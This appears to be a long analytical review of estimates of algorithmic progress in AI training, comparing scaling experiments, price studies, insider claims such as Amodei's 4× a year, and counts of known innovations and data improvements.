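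Gundlach and colleagues combine their own fits with the actual growth in training compute for notable models, 4.1× a year. They find that the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×. A comparison at a fixed performance target would show no further progress after the switch from LSTMs, because the gap between the two curves is fixed at any given level of loss.

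The statistical models fitted to published results mostly assume that gains are the same at every scale. If that assumption is wrong, the models can attribute to the date an improvement that came from a steeper scaling curve combined with growing compute. Ho and colleagues tried a formula in which progress changes only the scaling exponents, and it predicted no better than one without progress. This is only mild evidence against scale dependence, because their formula changes the exponents gradually, whereas an architecture switch would change them abruptly.

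### How much the extrapolation can bear

The LSTM curve is much weaker evidence than its tight fit suggests. Gundlach and colleagues fitted it to results from 10^16 FLOP upwards, and their largest LSTM, with 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, used only about 10^17 FLOP. An LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP to match the 2023 transformer in the reconstruction. The fit covers about one order of magnitude, and the reconstruction extends it by eight more. Even the 29× gap seems to involve some extrapolation, because the fitted curve implies that an LSTM needs nearly 10^18 FLOP to reach the target used for that comparison.

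Small errors in the exponents therefore have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, which is equivalent to an LSTM exponent of about 0.074 or 0.060 instead of 0.067. When they kept the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they let that loss change too, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but this wider range means little because it includes curves that contradict the measurements. In all these cases, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

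The choice of irreducible loss matters much less. In the formula for G, the rate at which the gain grows with compute depends only on the ratio of the exponents, and a different irreducible loss moves both exponents in the same direction. A different dataset might not change the ratio either, but nobody has tested this. The dataset could matter because Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for compute is 0.154, far above the 0.093 in these experiments. The reconstruction uses their scaling law for the Kaplan-to-Chinchilla step and the small-scale fits for the rest, so it multiplies gains from two quite different curves.

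Several features of the runs could make the LSTM's exponent too low:

- During training, the LSTM's error signal travels back through at most 32 tokens, while the transformer can learn from all 128 in a sequence.
- The table that represents the 50,257 vocabulary entries takes up about 94% of the parameters in the largest LSTM, but less than half in the largest transformer. The experiment therefore says little about how a large recurrent network would scale.
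- Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning could narrow the gap.

Later researchers traced the errors in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling exponents to small models, uncounted vocabulary parameters and a poorly chosen warm-up. The new experiments count all parameters, but their models are also very small, so their exponents could be wrong too. Longer sequences would probably favour the transformer, however, so the experiments could instead understate its advantage.

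The study's estimate of the total gain fell from over 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP in an earlier version, discussed in Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, to 3,360× at a lower compute level in the current one. The earlier figure was almost exactly enough to explain Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. The lower compute level accounts for only about a factor of two of the drop, so most of it must come from changes to the runs or the fits. The measured gaps changed little, from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16 in the earlier version to 7.9× and 29× at about the same compute in the current one. The annual rate was also fairly stable, falling from 2.23× to 2.1×. The measured gaps are therefore the safest results to rely on, followed by the annual rate and then the total.

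Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data and left post-training outside the study's scope, though both could matter a great deal. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent innovations do. He calls for similar experiments at larger scale that also measure the gains from data and post-training.

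Progress since 2019 is also hard to reconcile with the reconstruction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain any of this. The other changes in the reconstruction multiply to less than 10×, or about 29× with the highest estimate for data. Part of the remaining gap may come from innovations after 2023 and from faster code, since the 700× measures time, not operations. Even so, the gap suggests that the reconstruction misses a lot of progress at modest scales.

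### Research that followed the growth of compute

Cunningham and colleagues still accept that progress has favoured large scales, and say that Gundlach and colleagues show this conclusively. The experiments are too small to be conclusive, but Cunningham and colleagues also offer an explanation that changes what the finding would imply.

They illustrate scale dependence with two simple models. In the usual one, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative, capability is

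min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 has no effect unless T also grows. If AI development worked like this, research without more compute would soon stop producing gains, which matters for forecasts of AI takeoff.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that growing compute may instead have caused the historical pattern, by leading researchers to algorithms suited to large scale. A laboratory that expects ten times more compute next year has good reason to look for methods that will work well at that scale, and less reason to perfect small training runs. A laboratory with fixed compute would have no incentive to search for methods it lacked the compute to use or test. It might find ways to get more out of small runs, as Cunningham and colleagues say academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists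 call this directed technical change. On this view, slow progress at small scale reflects where researchers chose to look, so it is weak evidence of how much progress was possible.

The NanoGPT speedrun offers some evidence that small models improve faster when people have a reason to work on them. Contestants cut the training time of one small model by a factor of 28, more than the 20× gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate eleven years of research produced at 10^16 FLOP. The comparison favors the contestants, because their factor includes tuning and faster code, and they could borrow ideas from laboratories with far more compute. A fairer test would give researchers a fixed small compute budget for several years and count only the operations saved by methods they developed within that budget.

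## Cheaper old capabilities and newly reachable ones

Catch-up progress is the reduction in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is algorithmic improvement that raises the highest capability attainable with the largest available compute. A method that saves more compute at larger scales can improve the largest models without greatly reducing the compute needed for older capabilities, and other methods do the reverse. Fixed-target comparisons, including Aaron Scher's median of 16× a year for recent models, measure catch-up progress.

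### How one change can affect them differently

A hypothetical graph plots a capability score against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. An old method gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the largest feasible training run uses 10^26 FLOP. The table gives invented scores for this method and two newer ones.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method | Method A | Method B |
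|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 10^23 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| 10^24 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 10^25 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| 10^26 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

Method A's line starts far above the old line on the left of the graph but is flatter, so the two meet at the right-hand edge. With Method A, a developer needs 10^22 FLOP instead of 10^24 to reach a score of 60, a hundredfold reduction, but the best attainable score is still 80.

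On the same graph, method B's line matches the old one up to 10^24 FLOP and then rises more steeply. A developer who wants a score of 60 saves no compute, but the best attainable score rises from 80 to 90. The old method would have needed 10^27 FLOP to reach 90.

When the new line is parallel to the old one, the saving is the same at every score, and catch-up and frontier progress are equal. Most of the fitted statistical models assume this, so their estimates cannot show whether the two differ.

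Distillation is the clearest real example of method A. The student model's line flattens as it nears the level of its teacher, which someone has to train first. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to match last year's best capability without raising this year's best.

It is hard to tell how much of the measured progress comes from distillation. In their 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues estimated progress among the models with the best algorithms for their date, first without known distilled models and then with them. Including them raised the rate from 8× to 9× a year when the first LLaMA family was used to estimate the effect of compute, and did not change it when either of the other two Llama families was used. Known distillation therefore made little difference, but the first sample may already have included some models whose distillation was not disclosed.

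### Gains before a capability first appears

Hernandez and Brown argue that efficiency often improves most before any system has a given capability. AlexNet classified images better than any earlier system, and older designs would have needed more compute to match it. The 44-fold reduction in compute that they measured starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out this earlier gain in efficiency.

They also give the example of DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games. They think simply scaling it up to play Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, needed to reach the same level. If we go back far enough, the only alternative is brute-force search, and the saving in compute becomes astronomically large.

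Counting newly reachable capabilities could raise estimates of algorithmic progress a lot. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiply these to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They suggest that new capabilities might represent a further gain of 100-fold or more. With an extra factor of 100, algorithmic progress over those six years would be 3.7× a year instead of 1.7×.

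The argument about brute-force search is convincing for the total gain but not for the rate, because it has no starting date. In the Go example, the DQN and AlphaGo papers came out two to three years apart, so a 1,000-fold gain would be 10× to 32× a year. The later 8-fold saving in Go took about a year. Progress may therefore have been faster before the capability appeared, but the 1,000-fold figure is only a guess.

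A better estimate would be difficult to get because nobody trained the old systems at the scale required. Researchers would have to extrapolate a scaling law far beyond the data, and the estimated compute saving could be infinite, as it was for the hardest ImageNet target. Hernandez and Brown say such extreme numbers may not mean much, and recommend looking at the whole graph of performance against compute instead.

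The answer also depends on what counts as scaling up an old method. Hernandez and Brown allow more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, but nothing cleverer. They first considered asking what an elite team from 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but nobody can observe that. They could have approximated it by hiring good physicists and mathematicians who didn't know modern methods, but this would have been very expensive.

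An arbitrary time limit can affect how much progress a study measures, as an example from mathematical optimisation shows. Robert Bixby, whose company sold optimisation software, tested programs from a 21-year period on 1,892 problems and found that their speed doubled every 13 months. If a program had not solved a problem after 30,000 seconds, he recorded its time as 30,000 seconds. Suppose an old program would have needed 3 million seconds and a new one needs 300. The true speed-up is 10,000-fold, but the recorded one is 100-fold. A longer time limit would raise measured progress, but only on problems that the old programs could not solve within 30,000 seconds.

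### More capability from the same compute

Another way to separate the two kinds of progress is to hold training compute constant and see how much capability rises. In an appendix to the benchmark study, Ho and colleagues did this at 19 levels of compute. At each level, they took models within a factor of about 1.4 of that amount, kept those that set a new capability record, and fitted a line to their scores over time. They measured the gains on the study's capability scale, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart.

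| Training compute (FLOP) | Levels tested | Capability gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.8 × 10^23 | 3 | 0.4–1.6 |
| 3.5 × 10^23 – 1.1 × 10^24 | 5 | 0.1–0.3 |
| 2.8–8.9 × 10^24 | 6 | 0.4–0.8 |
| 1.8–2.8 × 10^25 | 3 | 0.2–0.4 |
| 3.5–4.5 × 10^26 | 2 | 1.2 |

The median gain is about 0.4 units a year. At that rate, going from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's would take about 2.6 years without any growth in compute.

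At the study's average effect of compute, 0.4 units is equivalent to an 11× increase in training compute, close to the median of 10× a year from the study's comparisons at fixed capability. The agreement adds little support for either estimate, because both methods use the same collection of models. The first measures the vertical gap between old and new models on the graph, and the second measures the horizontal gap.

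Growth in the best capability overall is a more useful check. Ho and colleagues estimate it at 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If compute grew 5× a year, it would account for about 0.27 units, leaving 0.28 for algorithms. The median of 0.4 may therefore be somewhat high, though adding it to the 0.27 from compute gives 0.67, which is still just within the interval.

Only the last row of the table is close to the largest training runs, so the other rows mostly describe smaller models catching up. The last row is also the least reliable. Each of its two levels has three models, and the compute ranges overlap so much that the two levels probably share most of their models. Its gain of 1.2 units a year is more than twice the growth in the best capability overall, so it can hardly be a lasting rate of frontier progress.

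Every model that raised the capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so some of the improvement at fixed training compute came from longer reasoning, which uses more compute when the models are run.

If better algorithms helped large models more, the gains should grow with compute. The table has no such pattern, but Ho and colleagues say they have too few frontier models at different scales to test the idea properly.

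### The falling price of known capabilities

Prices measure only catch-up, because nobody can sell a capability that no model has. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, recovered prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages. They combined the cheapest price for each model with the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, which gave the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted

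log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × date

where the logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). The coefficient c is the yearly change in cost at a fixed score.

Their main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition. They summarise this as 5× to 10× a year. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, they had only 13 data points and estimated a 4.7× fall a year, with an interval that includes no fall.

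They next tried to remove the effect of falling profit margins by looking only at open models. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Finally, they adjusted for cheaper hardware. The table gives annual factors with 90% intervals.

| Sample | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models, beaten models removed | 5.3× (2.4×–11.5×) | 11.7× (5.3×–25.9×) |
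| Open models, beaten models removed | 4.6× (2.2×–9.6×) | 4.7× (1.9×–11.3×) |
| Same, after hardware adjustment | 3.2× (1.5×–6.8×) | 3.3× (1.4×–7.9×) |
| All open models | 1.2× (0.6×–2.4×) | 2.7× (1.4×–5.2×) |
| Same, after hardware adjustment | 0.85× (0.4×–1.7×) | 1.9× (1.0×–3.6×) |

The estimate of about 3× a year for algorithmic progress comes from the third row and depends heavily on removing the beaten models. With all open models included, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score rose by about 18% a year after the hardware adjustment, though the interval also includes a fall in cost.

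Gundlach and colleagues have a good reason to remove beaten models, since a buyer who cares only about cost and score would not choose them. Many of these models were probably built for speed or for other tasks. But removing them makes the decline look faster than it is, much as selecting record lows in compute does. Early models have few predecessors to beat them, while later ones stay in the sample only if they are unusually cheap or good.

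The adjustment for competition is also uncertain. Dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open models gives an estimate that competition lowered prices by 1.15× a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5× on AIME. A company earns the same profit margin on a token whichever test it is used for, so much of this difference must come from chance or from which models are in each sample.

The hardware step may contain a small error. It multiplies each rate by 0.7, assuming that hardware costs fall 30% a year. But the source found that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, according to its title in the paper's reference list. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give about 3.5× for GPQA Diamond and 3.6× for AIME.

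Prices fell much faster for better models, by about 31× a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores compared with 1.7× in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the better models more. In a middle band, closed models suddenly became much cheaper but open ones did not, and they think competition was the cause.

While known capabilities were getting cheaper, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement in scores was associated with more expensive runs. Scores rose by 1.30 logits a year among the models used for the main results, but by only 0.68 after Gundlach and colleagues controlled for cost. On AIME, controlling for cost made less difference, reducing the rate from 2.6 to 2.2 logits a year.

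### Why price studies disagree

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by a median of 50× a year. Their estimates for different tasks and performance levels ranged from roughly 10× to 1,000×. The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses, so if tokens become 10 times cheaper but a reasoning model writes five times as many, the cost of the task only halves.

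Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason for their lower figures. Their data also start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early decline, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Token use probably isn't the whole explanation. Zhu (2026) writes in *The Price of Intelligence* that a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given performance had fallen about 13× a year since 2023. Emberson and Roodman allowed for token use by taking the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget at each performance level.

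Zhu's own estimate for tokens is far lower. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average listed price at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7×, with a 95% interval of 1.1× to 2.4×. This average includes every model in the sample, even those with few buyers, while the other studies follow the cheapest way to get a given result. In a check on 56 models from 2025, weighting by usage raised the estimated annual fall from 7× to about 21×.

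The capability scale also affects Zhu's result. Leaving out six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of models, but lowered the estimated fall to 1.4× or 1.5× a year. A price index depends on the distances between models, and two scales can rank models almost identically but space them differently. The same problem could affect the capability gains at fixed compute. Ho and colleagues found that the growth of the best capability stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year when they dropped benchmarks at random. This is reassuring, but it is a weaker test than dropping the most suspect benchmarks.

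Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task rose or fell. Zhu reported in an early version of the paper that this price had stopped falling, but withdrew the claim in the revised version. The new estimates switch between a rise and a fall depending on the length and start of the period. Using 7-month windows, starting in September 2025, gives a rise of 2.2× a year. Using 13-month windows, starting in March 2026, gives a fall of 1.6× a year, and a single fit from April 2025 gives a rise of 1.4× a year. The intervals for all three estimates include no change.

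The main cause is poor data on token use. Artificial Analysis measured each model's tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. Zhu's task prices also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options, so they do not contradict the 13× figure.

### A weak check on training efficiency

The remaining price decline of about 3× a year looks like support for the similar estimate of training progress by Ho and colleagues in 2024. But the two measure different things. The price of a task can be written as

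price = tokens per task × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

where the markup is the price divided by the cost of running the model. Cheaper hardware and better use of chips lower the cost per operation. Competition lowers the markup, and a company that wants customers may sell below cost for a while. Training compute appears nowhere in the formula. Better training lowers the price only indirectly, mainly by letting a smaller model reach the same score.

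This indirect effect should be smaller than the saving in training. Gundlach and colleagues note that a model's parameter count is roughly proportional to the square root of its training compute, and that the compute needed to run it is roughly proportional to its parameter count. If the training compute for a given score falls 3×, the model needs about 1.7 times fewer parameters and is about 1.7 times cheaper to run. Training efficiency would have to improve about 10× a year for this effect alone to lower prices 3.2× a year. When both rates are near 3×, either something besides better training is also lowering prices or the price estimate is too high.

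Several things could explain the gap. Developers can distil a larger model, or train a small one on far more text than is efficient, which uses more training compute but makes the model cheaper to run. They can also serve many users at once on the same chips. Any of these can lower prices without reducing the training compute needed for a capability.

Evidence from image recognition is more favourable to the comparison. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a network at AlexNet's level halved every 15 months, almost the same as the 16 months for training. At ResNet-50's level, the figures were 13 months for running and 17 for training. However, both totals include the operations needed to process one image, so the two rates were bound to be related. Hernandez and Brown also had far fewer data points on the compute for running networks.

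Gundlach and colleagues cite as further support a study of energy efficiency that found a 3.1× gain from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. That is about 1.8× a year, so the study supports a rate slower than 3× a year. They seem to use the yearly rate in their conclusion, where they describe the 1.7× fall in price for the weakest models as close to the energy results.

Listed prices may also differ from what customers pay. Zhu describes one model that had three prices at launch: a discounted price from its developer, another on a site that records developers' prices, and a third from companies hosting it. Large customers can also negotiate private discounts, and it is unclear whether these have grown or shrunk.

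Researchers could avoid most of these problems by running open models from different years on the same hardware and counting the operations each needs to complete a set of tasks. The results would not depend on profit margins or chip prices, though distillation and extra training of small models would still affect them.

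## Claims from inside the laboratories and counts of known innovations

People at the leading AI laboratories know about methods and results that are never published. The best-known estimate from one of them is Amodei's guess, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), that algorithmic progress was "maybe ~4x/year". He compared this with the 1.68× a year that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers in 2020, when they were on his team at OpenAI, and said progress had probably sped up a lot since.

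### What the 4× figure counts

Amodei describes progress as a stream of "compute multipliers". A 2× multiplier lets a developer reach the same score on a coding task at half the cost. He says every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and very occasionally about 10×. To progress at 4× a year, a company would need seven or eight 1.2× multipliers a year, two 2× multipliers a year, or one 10× multiplier every 20 months.

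It is unclear what the 4× includes. Amodei's examples are changes to a model's architecture and better ways of running it on existing chips, and he adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. He also says the 1.68× figure left out efficiency and hardware, which suggests that his own figure may include them. Later in the essay he calls the 4× a fall in cost. If the 4× includes hardware, and computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year, the rest is about 3.1× a year. The 4× probably excludes the training of reasoning models, which Amodei treats separately as a change of paradigm.

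Amodei gives no data for the guess, but he compares one pair of models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, which came close to US models 7 to 10 months older. Amodei thinks V3 was still worse, by a factor of about two in compute. These numbers imply progress of 1.9× to 2.4× a year if Sonnet cost $20 million, and 5.5× to 11.5× if it cost $50 million. The comparison is consistent with 4× but hardly narrows the range, and some of the gap could come from differences between the two companies rather than progress over time.

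Amodei's purpose in writing the essay could also have influenced the figure. He wanted to show that DeepSeek's low costs were normal and that the United States should keep restricting chip exports to China. DeepSeek looks less remarkable if costs normally fall quickly. But fast progress could also be used to argue against export controls, because it lets a country do more with fewer chips, so his incentives did not all favour a high number.

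Internal testing is a more likely source of bias. Laboratories test ideas in small training runs, and Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many of these ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Suppose a laboratory adopts eight changes in a year, each of which gives a 1.2× gain in small tests but only 1.1× in the final run. Multiplying the test results gives a total gain of 4.3×, but the real gain is 2.1×. Small tests can also make progress look too slow, because some methods only help at large scale.

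### Post-training

The other insider estimate, that post-training progresses at 3× a year, comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI. The policy sets out when the company must test its models and strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning for it. A 2025 version required Anthropic to judge whether a model would stay below the policy's danger thresholds barring surprising advances in post-training. Overestimating progress is safer than underestimating it when making that judgment, so the figure may be too high.

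A single post-training method can improve a model much more than tripling its training compute would. Ho lists a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that one method usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. The estimate is rough, and a list of successful methods does not show how often developers find new ones.

### Speed-ups that are not training efficiency

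Anthropic and OpenAI published internal measurements in 2026 that are easy to mistake for rates of algorithmic progress. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a test the company runs on every new model. The new model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests for correct results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026.

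Going from 3× to 52× in eleven months is equivalent to 22× a year. This figure measures how much better Claude became at one programming exercise, though it happens to be close to some of the estimates from recent models. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. A skilled person can make the same code four times faster in four to eight hours, so some of the improvements were easy to find.

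The same essay also contains a 4× figure unrelated to Amodei's. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much work. Anthropic thinks the true effect was somewhat smaller.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. Both figures measure inputs to research, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest because other steps become bottlenecks. It also notes that its available compute grew a lot over the same period, which would allow more experiments even without better agents. Neither company's statement gives a yearly rate for training efficiency.

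Outsiders can't tell how representative these numbers are. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A company has reason to publish its most striking measurements, which would make progress look too fast, and to hide its most valuable methods, which would make progress look too slow.

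### Adding up the known innovations

Another way to test the insiders' figures is to list the innovations that researchers know about and multiply their gains. Steven Byrnes did this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised heavily in February 2026 after readers' criticism. He says he is not remotely an expert and has no experience of training language models. He sorts the innovations into five groups:

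| Group | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm, after the transformer | Mixture of experts, better optimisers | Probably under 10× since 2018 |
| Longer contexts | Attention that needs less memory | Very important, but no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Faster chip code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
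| Data | Expert-written examples, synthetic text, distillation | Raises efficiency by an unknown amount |
| New kinds of training | Human feedback, long reasoning, images | Not really measurable as efficiency |

The 10× is roughly the product of 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of 2× for everything they did not test. Spread over eight years, it is only about 1.3× a year.

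Byrnes finds this impossible to reconcile with Amodei's figure of 4× a year, which would compound to 16,000× over seven years. Allowing for some imprecision, he takes Amodei to be claiming at least 3,000×. Several readers objected that Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, not the average since 2018. Byrnes doubts that progress has sped up much, because the easiest improvements should have come first. One reader replied that many more researchers are now looking for improvements.

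The readers' interpretation of Amodei is better, because he says explicitly that progress has sped up. If the rate was 1.68× a year from 2018 to 2020 and then rose steadily to 4× by 2025, the total gain would be about 330×. That is far more than 10×, but better data and hardware tuning could plausibly account for much of the difference.

Byrnes also suspects double-counting. Suppose a laboratory doubles its number of chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then improve the code until utilisation is back at 60%, and they might record this as a 1.5× multiplier. Anyone who multiplies the doubling in chips by 1.5 gets a threefold increase, but the compute actually used has only doubled.

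An early version of the post credited hardware tuning with up to 20×. One reader replied that utilisation in large training runs had changed by less than a factor of two in six years, and listed these figures:

| Training run | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 (one chip) | 30% |
| PaLM, 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4, 2025 | 39% |

The reader said Claude wrote most of the comment, so its figures need checking, but Byrnes accepted the point. He now thinks most of this work only keeps utilisation steady as clusters grow. The largest rise in the table, from 30% to 55% in five years, is about 1.1× a year, so hardware tuning can explain very little of a 4× rate unless people count the losses it prevented.

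The same reader thought Byrnes was too pessimistic about the core algorithm, because the field has produced more than 40 innovations and Gundlach and colleagues tested only six. However, the total gain depends much more on the average size of each innovation's gain than on the number of innovations. Forty gains of 5% would multiply to 7×, forty of 10% to 45×, and forty of 20% to about 1,500×. The reader credited one optimiser, Muon, with about 2×, but in carefully tuned comparisons the best alternatives to AdamW were only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast. One of Gundlach's co-authors added that they had deliberately stopped at 2023, before many of the listed innovations.

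Such lists could also miss unpublished know-how. The reader pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, needed roughly a tenth as much compute to reach a given score on HellaSwag as two families of open models from 2023, and that nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explained the difference. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times more text from books. Either way, DeepMind in 2021 seems to have been well ahead of the public methods of 2023, so public lists probably understate what insiders can do.

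Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold drop. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, hardware tuning 2.5× and better data 8×. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100×, or 1.9× a year. The split shows that his account is possible, but it does not confirm any of the factors, because he chose them to multiply to 600.

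### The million-fold check and the role of data

Ho doubts his own estimate of 10× a year after a similar attempt to add up the gains from known innovations. The estimate implies a million-fold gain from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture of experts and different forms of attention and position encoding, but Ho cannot see how such changes could add up to that much.

The check is a strong argument against a constant 10× a year since 2019. It is a weaker argument against 10× a year today, because Ho thinks progress may have accelerated with the recent growth of post-training. If progress ran at 3× a year for four years and 10× for two, the total would be about 8,000×. Ho's 10× estimate also covers post-training, while Amodei says DeepSeek-V3 had only the tiny amount of reinforcement learning typical before reasoning models. Even Amodei's own estimate of 4× a year would give about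 4,000× over six years, much more than the known changes to architecture and optimisers can explain.

Ho thinks most of the missing gain comes from better data, and credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for this. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more text, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data. Each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell.

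Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence and that his case is "theoretically just vibes". The spending shows that laboratories expect better data to improve their models, but not how much compute it saves. The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 is more persuasive, though training on more text also takes more compute, and Millidge does not separate the two effects. His explanation also implies that some of the gain is narrow, because he expects Llama 2 to answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, and nobody tests models on that subject.

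Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar example in discussing data quality and post-training. The open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But a small model can train on many more tokens, so the reduction in training compute could be much smaller than 90×.

Data is a less obvious explanation for the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which uses perplexity on fixed texts. Byrnes argues that better training data helps only slightly on such a measure, but this seems to understate its effect. In an example from Ho and colleagues, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text improved one model's perplexity as much as nearly four years of progress would at their measured rate.

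Millidge proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a very similar experiment. The experimenters took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

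At 10^19 FLOP, better data produced a 12.0× gain over the six years, and better model recipes produced a 3.7× gain. Since gains multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. The recipe gain is also compatible with Byrnes's 10×, because OLMo-2 does not use mixture of experts, which he estimates provides about 3×.

The two gains multiply to 44×, but going directly from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 ones gave only 1.57× a year, or 15× in total. The experimenters say the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because separate effects of recipe and data explain 88% of the variation in scores. But if they were fully independent in terms of compute, the joint gain should have been close to 44×. Overlap between them, noisy benchmark scores or extrapolation could explain the shortfall, so the two-thirds share is only approximate.

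The experiment probably understates progress at the frontier. It leaves out synthetic data, expert-written examples and post-training, and it is too small to show the full value of changes that keep large runs stable or make long contexts practical. The experimenters think the main contribution of model research was to make larger amounts of compute usable, which a comparison at fixed compute does not capture. On the other hand, filtering may help small models more than large ones. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and a developer who filters too strictly has to repeat the remaining text many times.

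### Where the estimates disagree

Insiders' central estimates are close to those of academic studies. Amodei's estimate of 4× a year, or about 3× without cheaper hardware, is similar to the 2024 study's 2.7×, its revised preferred model's 3.9× and the 3.5× from time horizons. Most estimates from recent models are higher, with central values from 6× to 20×. Known innovations support a lower rate. Byrnes's 10× for algorithms over eight years is about 1.3× a year, and the experiment's 12× for data over six years is about 1.5×. Multiplying these annual rates gives about 2.0×, while the experiment's joint measurement gives 1.57× a year.

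The agreement between insiders' and academics' estimates is weak support for either, because it rests on a single guess by Amodei, who doesn't explain it or make its scope clear. He had also seen at least some of the published estimates, since he links to one next to his own.

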